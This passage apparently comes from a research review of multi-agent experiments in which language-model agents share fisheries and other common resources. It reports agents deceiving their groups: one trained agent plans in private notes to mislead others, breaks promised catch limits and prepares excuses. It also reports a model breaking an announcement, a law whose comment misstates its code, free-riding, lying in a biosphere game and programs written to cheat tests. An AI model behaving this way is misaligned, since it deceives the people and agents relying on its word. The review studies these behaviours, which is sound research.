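The closest evidence on how AI agents would fish comes from simulations. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which many later experiments have reused. Five copies of one language model play fishers who share a lake for twelve months. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch, the simulation reveals what everyone took, and the agents discuss it in ordinary language.

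The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month the remaining fish double, up to that maximum. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Piatti and colleagues used the same arithmetic in two other settings, in which shepherds graze sheep on a shared pasture and factory owners pollute a shared river.

### The safe catch

The group can safely take at most 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 tons per agent, because the 50 tons left double to 100 and fill the lake again. Agents that do this every month catch 120 tons each over the year, compared with 20 tons each if they empty the lake in the first month.

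Taking slightly too much is almost as bad. The table shows what happens if each agent tries to take 12 tons a month.

| Month | Fish at start | Total catch | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 (all that remains) | 0 |

A catch 20% above the sustainable level exhausts the stock in three rounds here, compared with fourteen in the logistic example. But if 10 tons remain and nobody fishes, the stock recovers fully in four months, so agents that notice a mistake early can repair it.

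Each agent still has some reason to cheat. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and one takes 11. The 49 tons left grow to only 98, so the next month the group has to limit its catch to 48 tons instead of 50 for the lake to refill. If all five share that cut equally, over the two months the greedy agent gains 0.6 tons, each of the others loses 0.4, and the group loses a ton in total.

### What the models of 2024 did

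Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each one five times in each setting. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Most of the other models never did, and many exhausted the resource in the first month.

The researchers then removed the discussions for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of their runs, and overuse rose by 22%. This figure is hard to interpret. Rehm (2026) points out in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* that the measure counts only catches in which a single agent takes more than the whole group safely could, so 12 tons taken by each member from a full lake would not count as overuse. Still, the result agrees with Ostrom's laboratory findings on communication. When the agents could talk, they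 mostly bargained and shared information, and only about 1% of what they said was excuses or punishment. They usually settled on a limit at or below the safe one.

In another test, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to settle on a catch before a fifth joined them, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of the others. The share of runs in which the fishery survived fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average agent's total catch fell by almost half. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others objected.

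### A moral principle or a number?

Piatti and colleagues had more success with a prompt based on universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" In one sentence added to each agent's memory, they told it that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the shared resource would shrink the next month. Groups lasted four months longer on average.

The sentence gave the agents the safe amount as well as inviting moral reflection, so they no longer had to work out how fast the fish regrow or divide the catch by five. They also had a selfish reason to use the number, since an agent that cares only about its own yearly catch does far better with 120 tons than with 20.

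Several results suggest that the models' success depended mainly on arithmetic. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models individually how much to take, with no group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. The models that did better on this test also lasted longer in the game. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, compared prompts and found that the gain came mainly from the numbers, since prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

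The clearest example is GPT-4o-mini, a small model whose copies emptied the lake in the first month of a 2025 test. With the universalisation sentence, they caught 120 tons each over the year, the same total as taking exactly 10 tons a month. It is unlikely that one sentence changed the model's goals so precisely.

This is encouraging for stewards, who can publish a safe limit more easily than they can change anyone's motives. But the limit has to be right, and nobody knows the stock or its growth as exactly in a real fishery as in the simulation. Even an agent that knows the limit can gain by exceeding it slightly.

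### Repeating the experiment

The GPT-4o-mini result comes from *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), in which Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues reran the fishery with eight of the original models, three times each, and reproduced the main findings. The fishery lasted the full year in every run with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, but collapsed within two months with the other six models. Adding the universalisation sentence prevented collapse with GPT-3.5 and both Llama 3 models, but not with the two older Llama 2 models.

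Agents can keep the fish population alive and still manage it poorly. GPT-4-turbo's copies caught the full 120 tons each, but GPT-4o's caught only about 71 because they left a lot of fish that they could safely have taken.

Among the newly tested models, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4-turbo. Translating the instructions into Japanese barely changed how long groups survived, although the researchers had wondered whether a language associated with collectivism would make agents more cooperative. DeepSeek-V3's copies caught less with the Japanese instructions, about 86 tons each instead of 119.

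The survival of mixed groups depended on how many careless agents they contained. Groups with four copies of DeepSeek-V3 and one GPT-4o-mini survived all three runs, groups with three and two survived one, and groups with a GPT-4o-mini majority collapsed almost at once. Much of this is because the first harvest comes before any discussion. If one agent takes 20 tons and the others take 10 each, the lake still regrows to 80, and the careful agents can persuade the careless one to cut back. With more careless agents, there may be few fish left by the time they talk. Careful partners were not always enough, though. Groups with four copies of GPT-4-turbo and one GPT-4o-mini lasted less than four months on average.

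Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the problem. Agents shared a house in which trash piled up, and each had to decide how much to remove at a loss to itself. The researchers describe the two problems as mathematically equivalent, but eight of eleven models lasted the year in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. They suggest loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as an explanation. They also noticed agents discussing a rota, as people do for household chores. A tendency to pick large numbers may also explain the difference, since it would lead a model to take too many fish but remove plenty of trash.

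### Models of 2025 and 2026

Neither greater capability nor longer reasoning has fixed the problem, but newer models handle the basic fishery better than most 2024 models did. Silverio et al. found that even a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the stock.

Rehm's experiment, published in September 2026, adds one rule, that each agent needs 7 tons a month to survive. An agent that catches less has to draw on its savings, and if these run out, it leaves the game for good. Five agents need 35 tons a month, well below the 50 that a full lake can supply. The table shows how eight models did in five runs each when they could talk but not make binding rules. The last column shows results for a version in which the lake's capacity shrinks from 100 tons to 65.

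| Model | Fishery lasted the year | Lasted and nobody starved | Catch as a share of the sustainable maximum | Nobody starved, shrinking lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 22% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 92% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 | 61% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 70% | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 88% | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 3 | 87% | 0 |
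| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 | 56% | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 0 | 59% | 0 |

Larger models did not reliably do better. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but on average fewer than two of its five agents were left at the end, and some starved even though the lake could have fed them all.

GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Its catch works out to exactly 7 tons per agent per month, the bare minimum, which is safe while the lake holds 100 tons. In the shrinking lake, all five agents can survive only by saving surplus fish from the good early months, and all of the model's runs there ended in the eighth month.

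Agents still do worse without discussion. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 games in each setting with copies of a Qwen3.5 model that could see one another's past catches but could not talk. The fishery lasted 5.6 months on average, the pasture 2.6 and the river 1.4. They also tried three methods in which each agent predicts what the others will do. Two lengthened the average game and one shortened it. They explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

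The paper's own method worked much better, with games lasting 10.2 months on average. Each agent asks whether the resource is one that the group has to divide, works out a division, and takes the share that goes with its own label. Like the universalisation sentence, this method helps agents find a suitable share, but they have to work it out themselves.

The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason did better in GovSim than general models of similar size. But Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. In the energy-reserve experiment, more reasoning clearly helped only one of three models.

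Rehm tested extended reasoning only in a harsher version of the simulation, in which the lake could eventually feed just four agents and the group could pass laws. With extended reasoning, the share of runs in which the fishery lasted and nobody starved rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, always because the group had removed members. Qwen 3.5 Flash did worse, with its average game shortening from 10.4 months to 2.8. Longer reasoning may lead a model to the sustainable catch or to a better argument for taking more.

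None of these experiments included the strongest models available in late 2026. Those models would almost certainly get the arithmetic right, but that would not show how they behave when they can gain by breaking an agreement.

### One agent that means to cheat

In *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), a group of five copies of Qwen3-32B sustained the fishery for the full year in all five runs. The researchers then replaced one copy with another that they had trained on invented documents, which described most users of AI assistants as trying to exploit other people. All 15 groups with the retrained copy failed, after 3.7 months on average.

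The replacement took 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others took 10. In every run, its private notes included plans to mislead the group. After promising a limit, it exceeded that limit in 82% of the following months. In one run, it decided to take 12 tons because it expected the others to accept such a small excess as a mistake, and it prepared that excuse before fishing.

Discussion did little good here because the agents could object to the cheating but not stop it. A model can also break its word without special training. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reproduces a fishing game in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would take nothing and then took 5 fish. The model reasoned that, because the others had taken nothing, its 5 fish would keep the total safely below the lake's limit of 9.

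When Kumar and colleagues trained all five agents on documents about users who help others, only 6 of 15 groups lasted the year, fewer than with the original model. The training may have damaged other skills, since the retrained models sometimes failed to answer in the format the game required.

### How much a fishing game can show

The tragedy of the commons probably appears many times in a language model's training data. If a prompt describes five fishers and a lake whose fish double every month, the model may reproduce the textbook answer. GovSim's code and results have been public since 2024, so newer models' training data may also include the game itself.

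The differences between settings fit this suspicion. Yuan and colleagues' fishery lasted four times as long as their polluted river, although the arithmetic was the same in both. But Piatti and colleagues offer another explanation, that the fishery involves only fish, while the other settings make agents convert between two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

Changing the growth rate would help show whether agents are reasoning out the safe catch or recalling it from memory. If the remaining fish grew by half each month instead of doubling, the safe catch from a full lake would fall to 6.7 tons per agent. Agents that kept taking the familiar 10 tons would run out of fish in the third month.

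GovSim's agents also have advantages that agents often lack elsewhere: they know the exact stock, see every catch after each harvest and can discuss it. The programs that retried their requests during GitHub's August outage could not discuss their use, and companies that download from a package registry do not see one another's totals. Results without discussion are therefore the better guide to these cases, though even Yuan and colleagues' silent agents could see what the others had taken.

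*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim's agents all have the same role and the same right to harvest, whereas on Maven Central a small share of addresses accounts for most of the traffic. The simulated groups also have only five agents, far fewer than a code host has. Most of the experiments ran each model only three to five times per setting, and in Rehm's table a single run separates 3 successes from 4.

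*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of models could match the overall level of cooperation in human groups even though individual agents behaved differently from individual people. Results also varied between models. Researchers therefore can't assume that a rule that works for people will work for agents, even if both groups cooperate at similar levels in a game.

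Perhaps the largest difference is that managing the fish is the whole task in GovSim. An AI agent that fixes a program has a different job, and it may download the same packages hundreds of times though nothing in its instructions suggests that others share the registry. A model that manages the simulated fishery perfectly could still fail to notice when it is using a shared resource in other work.

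## When agents learn, or users copy the agents that earn most

The models in GovSim finished their training before they began to fish, but some agents keep learning from their own rewards, and users can replace an agent with one that earns more. Either process can lead to overuse, even though each change looks like an improvement to whoever makes it.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The agents were small neural networks, far simpler than a language model, that moved around a grid and collected apples.

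The apples are a stock resource. A picked apple can grow back in the same place, and the chance that it does so in any step depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The chance is 10% with five or more, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A gap in a full patch therefore takes about 10 steps to fill on average, and a gap beside a single apple takes about 100. An empty patch stays empty until the game restarts after 1,000 steps.

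### Better harvesters, fewer apples

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest apples sustainably. Groups of agents went through three phases. At first they wandered at random and apples stayed plentiful. They gradually learned to head for the densest patches, and after about 900 games they harvested so fast that the apples ran out around halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

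The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 games because the agents started fighting. Each agent had a beam that removed anyone it hit from the game for 25 steps. Firing it earned nothing directly, so the agents stopped using it early on. Once apples were scarce, hitting a rival left more for the attacker. The more the agents fought, the fewer were harvesting at any moment. If twelve agents each got hit after every 75 steps of play, an average of three would be out of the game at a time, leaving nine to harvest.

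The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers switched the beam off, the agents used the apples much less sustainably. Agents fired the beam to get rid of competitors, not to punish overuse, and none had learned to spare the apples for the group's sake.

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out, and generally kept the apples there healthy. The others exhausted most of the rest of the map and collected fewer apples. The armed agent was in much the same position as the sole owner of Gordon's fishery.

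When every agent had a beam, walls made the results more unequal, because an agent could easily defend a region with one entrance. On a map with one especially fertile region, the first agent to learn this defense stayed ahead permanently. Its lead faded where the regions were equally fertile, and it had no lasting lead on maps with several entrances to each region or no walls.

DeepMind later put versions of this game into Melting Pot, a collection of more than 80 tests that place trained agents among unfamiliar ones. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward did worse overall than agents trained on their own reward. One reason was that some had trained only with cooperative partners, so greedy unfamiliar agents could exploit them.

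Newer learning methods do better. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), five copies of a trained agent shared the apples with two greedy agents. The five scored 1.63 on average, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit the others scores 1.

### From an instruction to a program

A language model usually stays the same between tasks, so an AI agent changes mainly when its operator switches models or gives it new instructions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated users who make such changes after seeing what others earn.

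The researchers asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to design strategies for repeated games. Each time, they requested either a collective or a selfish strategy, using synonyms such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic". The model first described its strategy in words and then turned the description into a short program. The researchers collected 512 programs for each model, attitude and game. Because the programs play without further help from the model, groups could be as large as 256.

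In the common-pool game, n users share a stock S for 20 rounds. In each round, a restrained user takes S/2n and a heavy user takes S/n. If R is the amount left, the next round starts with

R + 2R(1 − R/K)

up to a maximum of K, which is also the starting stock. The researchers set K to 4n, so four users start with 16. If all four hold back, each takes 2, and the remaining 8 regrow to 16. If all four take the heavy share, each takes 4 and nothing is left. R is then zero in that round and every later one, so a single round of universal heavy use destroys the resource for good.

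The table shows the calculated results if each of four users does the same thing in all 20 rounds. Welfare is the group's total, scaled so that 0% means everyone takes the heavy share at once and 100% means everyone holds back until the last round and then takes the rest.

| Heavy users | Each restrained user earns | Each heavy user earns | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | – | 95% |
| 1 | 23 | 46 | 65% |
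| 2 | 6 | 12 | 14% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4% |
| 4 | – | 4 | 0% |

The programs in the models can do better than this because they react to the stock and to how many others held back in earlier rounds. A "selfish" program doesn't always choose heavy use.

Willis and colleagues mixed each model's collective and selfish programs in every proportion. Groups of Gemini's programs coped best as the selfish share grew, especially in a second game, where players decide whether to contribute to a common fund. Gemini's selfish programs were much more likely than the other models' to start by cooperating, although its collective programs were the least cooperative of the three models'.

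Small groups in the common-pool game did well even when most members ran Gemini's selfish programs. In one test with groups of four, 88% of users ended up with selfish programs, nearly all of them Gemini's, and welfare was 94%, about what four users who always hold back would achieve. In the same test with groups of 64, 94% of users ended up with selfish programs, mostly GPT's and Claude's, and welfare was 8%.

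The wording of the instruction also mattered. In the common-pool game, when the instruction used the word "collective" itself, all three models wrote programs that behaved more like the selfish ones than like those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". An operator's request for restraint may therefore fail because of the words used.

### When users copy higher earners

Those final shares come from the imitation experiment. It starts with 512 users who have different models and attitudes. They play in random groups, and then each user compares earnings with another user picked at random and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying is

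1/(1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how far ahead the other user is, with earnings scaled from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly earnings matter. With β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and one who is ahead by 0.5 about 62% of the time. This is a mild preference, but it acts again in every generation.

The table shows the users' final choices in the common-pool game with β = 1, when each user played 16 games per generation. Playing only four games per generation made little difference.

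| Model and attitude | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 7% | 9% |
| Claude, selfish | 1% | 36% |
| Gemini, collective | 42% | 4% |
| Gemini, selfish | 42% | 13% |
| GPT, collective | 6% | 7% |
| GPT, selfish | 2% | 31% |
| **Welfare** | **90%** | **14%** |

In the common-fund game, welfare was 63% in groups of four and 4% in groups of 64. In a third game, where enough players must contribute to prevent a disaster, it was 57% in groups of four and 23% in groups of 64.

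Giving earnings more weight (β = 4) cut the collective share in the common-pool game to 12% in groups of four and 6% in groups of 64. Welfare in the small groups still rose to 94%, because Gemini's fairly restrained "selfish" programs took over. A steward would learn little from the label on an agent's instructions without seeing how the agent behaves.

An earlier version of the study, with six mostly older models and an "exploitative" attitude instead of the selfish one, found the same effect of group size. Welfare in the common-pool game fell from 73% in groups of four to 5% in groups of 64. Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative programs won 98 of the 100 runs with large groups, whereas in the newer version GPT's selfish programs did nearly as well as Claude's. The effect of group size therefore looks more reliable than the ranking of the models.

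### Why restraint pays less in a larger group

If everyone else always holds back, a user who also holds back for one round leaves 2 extra units in the pool, but the whole group shares the benefit. Over the following rounds, that user gets back about 0.7 units in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

If a user takes the heavy share in all 20 rounds while everyone else holds back, it earns 46 instead of 40 in a group of four, and 79 instead of 40 in a group of 64. In the small group, a second user that did the same would earn 12 instead of 23. In the large group, a user earns more by switching to heavy use, however many others have already switched.

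Users who imitate others copy the behavior that earns the most on average across many groups. If half the population always holds back and half never does, restrained users in random groups of four earn about 16 on average and heavy users about 13. Restrained users earn less than heavy users in the same group, but their average is higher because they are more often in groups whose stock survives. In groups of 64, nearly every group is close to half and half, so heavy users earn almost twice as much as restrained users, and restraint dies out.

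Group size can also change behaviour when agents aren't competing for a resource. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) gave language models a coordination task. They found that interaction can strengthen or even overturn the models' individual preferences, and that the effect doesn't grow linearly with the number of agents. City St George's, a university in London, quotes the researchers as advising tests of a range of group sizes, because behaviour can change qualitatively from one size to another. This is another reason for caution about GovSim's groups of five.

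### How far the result carries over

The newer study used three small, cheap models at low reasoning effort. Stronger models can write much better programs. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs for an apple-gathering game with ten agents, using each model's maximum thinking budget. After test runs and revisions, Gemini's programs shared the apples almost equally. The best programs gave each agent its own territory and never used the beam.

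But the same program controlled all ten agents, which turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem, as Gallego (2026) points out in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*. In that study, Claude Opus 4.6 redesigned the process another model used to write the programs. When its goal was to help the worst-off agent, the agents took turns at the unrewarded work of cleaning a river so that apples could grow. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, this reduced the total harvest by only 1%.

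Capable models can thus coordinate one operator's agents, which matters if that operator runs most of the agents on a resource. But they may not limit their use when other operators' agents could take what they leave. In the earlier version of their study, Willis and colleagues found that more capable models wrote better collective strategies but also more effective exploitative ones.

The game allows only two levels of use, one twice the other, which makes collapse unrealistically fast. This exaggerates the damage but doesn't create the incentive to overuse, since users in the congestion game could choose any amount and still took far too much. Unlike users of most real resources, the players also know which round is the last, and the selfish programs nearly always take the heavy share in it.

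Anonymity is a more serious limitation. A program has data on how many others held back but not on which ones, so it can retaliate only by taking more itself, which also hurts the users who held back. If a steward can identify accounts, reputation and sanctions become possible.

Heavy use is also free in the game, whereas many real users face bills and limits. In the common-pool game, the extra share is never worth more than 2 units, so a fee of 2 for each round of heavy use would remove the gain in a group of any size. The results therefore apply best to free or flat-rate services with weak limits, such as package registries before they began throttling heavy users, and apply little to services that charge for each request.

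Users rarely know what others' agents earn, and many keep the product they have because it is familiar or because switching is a hassle. Willis and colleagues present the imitation experiment as a study of where competition pushes users, not how quickly they will get there. Competition could also affect developers, since a model that takes more for its users may sell better.

### Reading a strategy before it runs

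Perolat and colleagues had to watch their agents play to find out what the agents had learned, because a neural network stores its behaviour in thousands of numbers. A program is easier to check, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) likewise describes programs written by language models as easier to interpret than neural networks.

The typical collective program that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote for the common-fund game contributes only if at least half the group did so in the previous round. If a whole group ran this program, one round in which fewer than half contributed would end cooperation permanently, because nobody would start again. Claude's typical collective program still contributes a quarter of the time when nobody else does, so a group running it would usually recover within a few rounds. A developer can see this difference by reading a few lines of code.

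Developers can also test a program in situations that may never arise in normal use. Willis and colleagues tested each program on all 5,461 histories of other players' choices that it could face in a four-player game of seven rounds. But a test with four players can miss a failure that appears only with 64, so developers also need to test large groups of copies, and copies mixed with greedier programs. Gallego warns that programs can be written to cheat such tests.

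Most AI agents that write code choose each step as they go, so nobody can read their whole strategy in advance. But their operators could put the parts that affect shared resources, such as retries and downloads, into a fixed program that the model cannot change. A steward could then inspect that program or publish an approved version. Users would still have a reason to replace it with one that uses more of the shared resources, unless the steward could detect the change or make it unprofitable.

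## Experiments that let agents make and enforce rules

A steward does not have to inspect every program if the users can set and enforce limits themselves, as Ostrom's villagers did. Researchers have begun to give language models ways to do this, usually one institution at a time.

### Laws written as programs

Rehm went furthest in letting agents make their own rules. In GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the simulated fishery, each of the five agents may propose a law after the month's harvest and discussion. Each law is a short Python program, which the simulation first runs on a copy of the fishery. If the law breaks the game's basic rules, the agent that proposed it gets up to two chances to fix it. The agents then vote after seeing a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every month from then on. Laws can cap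 catches, set penalties, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the game.

In the lake that holds 100 tons, the fishery lasted the year and nobody starved in 30 of 40 runs when agents could make laws, compared with 21 of 40 when they could only talk. This gain of 22.5 percentage points was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons. Almost half of the gain came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose fishery collapsed in every run without laws but lasted the year in four of five runs with them. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, falling from three successes to one.

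The gain from laws disappeared when the lake shrank. With a final capacity of 65 tons, 2 of 40 runs succeeded with or without laws. With a final capacity of 56 tons, only 1 of 40 runs succeeded with laws, although a full lake supplies 28 tons a month, enough for four agents to take 7 tons each.

In that one run, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an "emergency population cap", a law that applied whenever the stock fell below 28 tons. At that level the stock shrinks unless the group takes less than 14 tons, which feeds only one agent, so the law removed the other four, including its author. It passed by three votes to two. Three of the four agents it would remove voted for it, and the agent it would keep voted against it. A comment in the program described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had been there from the start, so their order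 on a list presumably decided who stayed.

Removing one agent at the start would have left enough fish for the other four. Agents often proposed removals but rarely passed them. Catch caps made up 47% of the 2,171 valid proposals across the three lakes and passed 35% of the time. Proposals that included immediately removing a named agent made up 17% and passed 1.6% of the time.

Support for removing agents depended heavily on how the ballot presented the removal. Rehm asked models to vote on several versions of a law that one group had passed. The law cuts catches in a crisis and removes agents that fall short of what they need. Only 8% voted for it when the ballot named an agent for immediate removal, but 55% did when the removal would come in some later crisis. Most voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes on the deferred version, so they had noticed it.

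Instructions had an even larger effect. In a similar test under the worst scarcity, agents accepted their own removal in 91% of votes after reading a note about duty to the community, and in 2.5% after reading one about self-interest. An operator could therefore largely decide how its agent votes by adding a paragraph to the agent's instructions.

The simulation enforces all these laws itself. It tracks every catch exactly and, by default, takes back whatever an agent catches above its cap. The agents don't have to count fish or confront offenders, the kind of work Törbel's official did in return for half the fines. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can choose good rules, but not whether they would enforce them.

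The simulation also caught some of the agents' mistakes. One group passed a law that topped up poor agents' savings without taking the money from the treasury. The law got through its trial run because no agents were poor at the time, but the simulation cancelled the payments whenever the law later triggered them.

### Paying to punish

Many experiments on punishment use public goods games, where players give to a common fund, rather than commons games, where they take from a shared stock. Both games tempt players to let others make the sacrifice, but players can resume paying into an empty fund at any time, while an emptied fishery may never recover. Models can also treat giving and taking differently, as they did when they shared a house full of trash instead of a lake.

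Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each in every round. The game multiplied all contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. If all seven play together, each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total but leaves the contributor about 0.77 tokens worse off.

In each round, the agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or take three away from it. The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

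| Player | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

The last four rows show three OpenAI models trained to reason at length, with o3-mini at two settings. Some free-rode far more than the ordinary models, though o3-mini at medium effort did not free-ride at all.

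These three reasoning models, o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, date from 2024 and early 2025, and the difference between them and ordinary models may have faded since. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models, with or without reasoning, consistently refuse to cooperate in one-off games of this kind.

All the models preferred rewards to punishments, while people did the opposite. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, the one spent and the three taken away. In the single run with o3-mini at high effort, agents punished so much that they earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Their contributions should have raised earnings to about 47.5, which implies that punishment reduced each agent's earnings by more than 10 tokens a round.

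Agents that write their own rules may not include punishment at all. *Internal vs. External*, a 2026 study, compared rules that agents agreed on in discussion with rules that an outside program improved by trial and error. In one example, the program produced an instruction to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10 tokens, at the punisher's expense. One group of agents instead agreed that the game would "automatically" deduct missing contributions. The simulation had no such mechanism, and each agent read the rule and decided whether to comply.

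*Restitution Over Deterrence* tested a different penalty in a commons game. One greedy outsider emptied a shared fishery within two or three rounds, and social pressure generally failed to stop it. Groups did 2.7 to 4.3 times better when they could vote by majority to return the outsider's catch to the water immediately. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well.

GovSim's lake shows why the speed of enforcement could matter. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake of 100 tons and an outsider takes 50. The remaining 10 tons double to 20, which is all the group has left if it only expels the outsider. Returning the outsider's catch before the fish reproduce would leave 60 tons, enough to refill the lake.

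Outside a simulation, nobody can put dead fish back or return used computing time. The Indian Ocean's tuna commission deducts a country's excess bigeye catch from a later allowance. This deduction is closer to the delayed version that worked less well.

Penalties also cannot deter an agent that doesn't remember them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents edit, adopts Ostrom's graduated sanctions but adds technical limits on what a misbehaving agent can do. Under the proposal, agents and their operators could look up any penalties in force. A similar lookup might help with the short blocks on Maven Central, which many organisations never noticed.

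### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. In most runs, eight agents shared the resource for up to six rounds. Four were candidates, instructed to play characters ranging from altruistic to competitive. In each round the candidates wrote plans, the other four voted, and everyone saw the winning plan before choosing how much to take, but nobody enforced it. Only the elected leader saw how much each agent had taken, and it could misreport the amounts to the others.

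Across three models, groups with elected leaders lasted more than twice as long as groups without leaders and harvested 55.4% more. The table shows results for GPT-4o when the instructions encouraged honesty.

| Leadership | Rounds survived | Total harvest | Runs that lasted all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 1.9 | 118 | 0% |
| Elected leader | 4.5 | 179 | 63% |
| Permanent competitive leader | 1.1 | 101 | 0% |
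| Permanent prosocial leader | 5.8 | 221 | 90% |

The best leader here was one the researchers appointed and told to care about the group. Elections helped mainly by reducing the risk of a bad leader. Voters usually preferred prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes.

Leadership may not explain the whole gain. The leaderless groups had no altruists, while altruists in some of the elected groups took only about 3 units a round, though each agent could safely take 6.25. This left more for everyone, no matter who led. The plans may also have helped just by suggesting a suitable amount to take, as the universalisation sentence did.

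In the harshest version of the fishery, Rehm tested a leader agent that could pass any valid law without a vote and that no law could remove. Six of 40 runs succeeded, compared with one of 40 under majority rule, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Reputation, contracts and mediators

Ren, Fu and colleagues built a reputation system in which agents judge one another and use those judgments to decide whom to deal with. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), they report that it prevented cooperation from collapsing. But reputation is less effective in a commons than in trade, because an agent that overfishes a shared lake can keep fishing even if the others refuse to deal with it. A bad reputation protects the fish only if it leads that agent to hold back or lets somebody limit its catch.

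Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation: playing repeatedly with the same partners, signing contracts and delegating decisions to a mediator. They tested six models in four games, none of which modeled a commons.

Their three-player public goods game shows how contracts and mediators work. If everyone contributes, each player earns 1.5. A player who holds back alone earns 2, but if nobody contributes, each earns 1. If the players sign a contract under which anyone who holds back pays 0.3 to each of the others, holding back alone earns 1.4, less than the 1.5 from contributing. A mediator could instead promise to contribute on the players' behalf only if all three delegate to it. A player who stays out can then earn no more than 1.

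Contracts and mediators worked best with capable models. Repeated play produced much less cooperation when partners kept changing, which suggests it would work poorly on a code host where strangers share the servers.

The researchers also simulated players switching to whatever earned more. Under these mechanisms the switching increased cooperation, whereas similar pressure had driven out restraint in the imitation experiment with groups of 64. The results differed because a good contract makes cooperation profitable for the individual. But the game itself made the payments and carried out the mediator's promises. On a package registry, the steward would probably have to do both.

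### False reports

Some rules depend on agents telling the truth about their own behaviour. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which agents build industry and weapons while wearing down a shared biosphere. Agents could announce their next attack. Some made false announcements even without permission to lie, and permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion. The agents depleted the biosphere less when they could see how much was left or had a record of who had kept their word.

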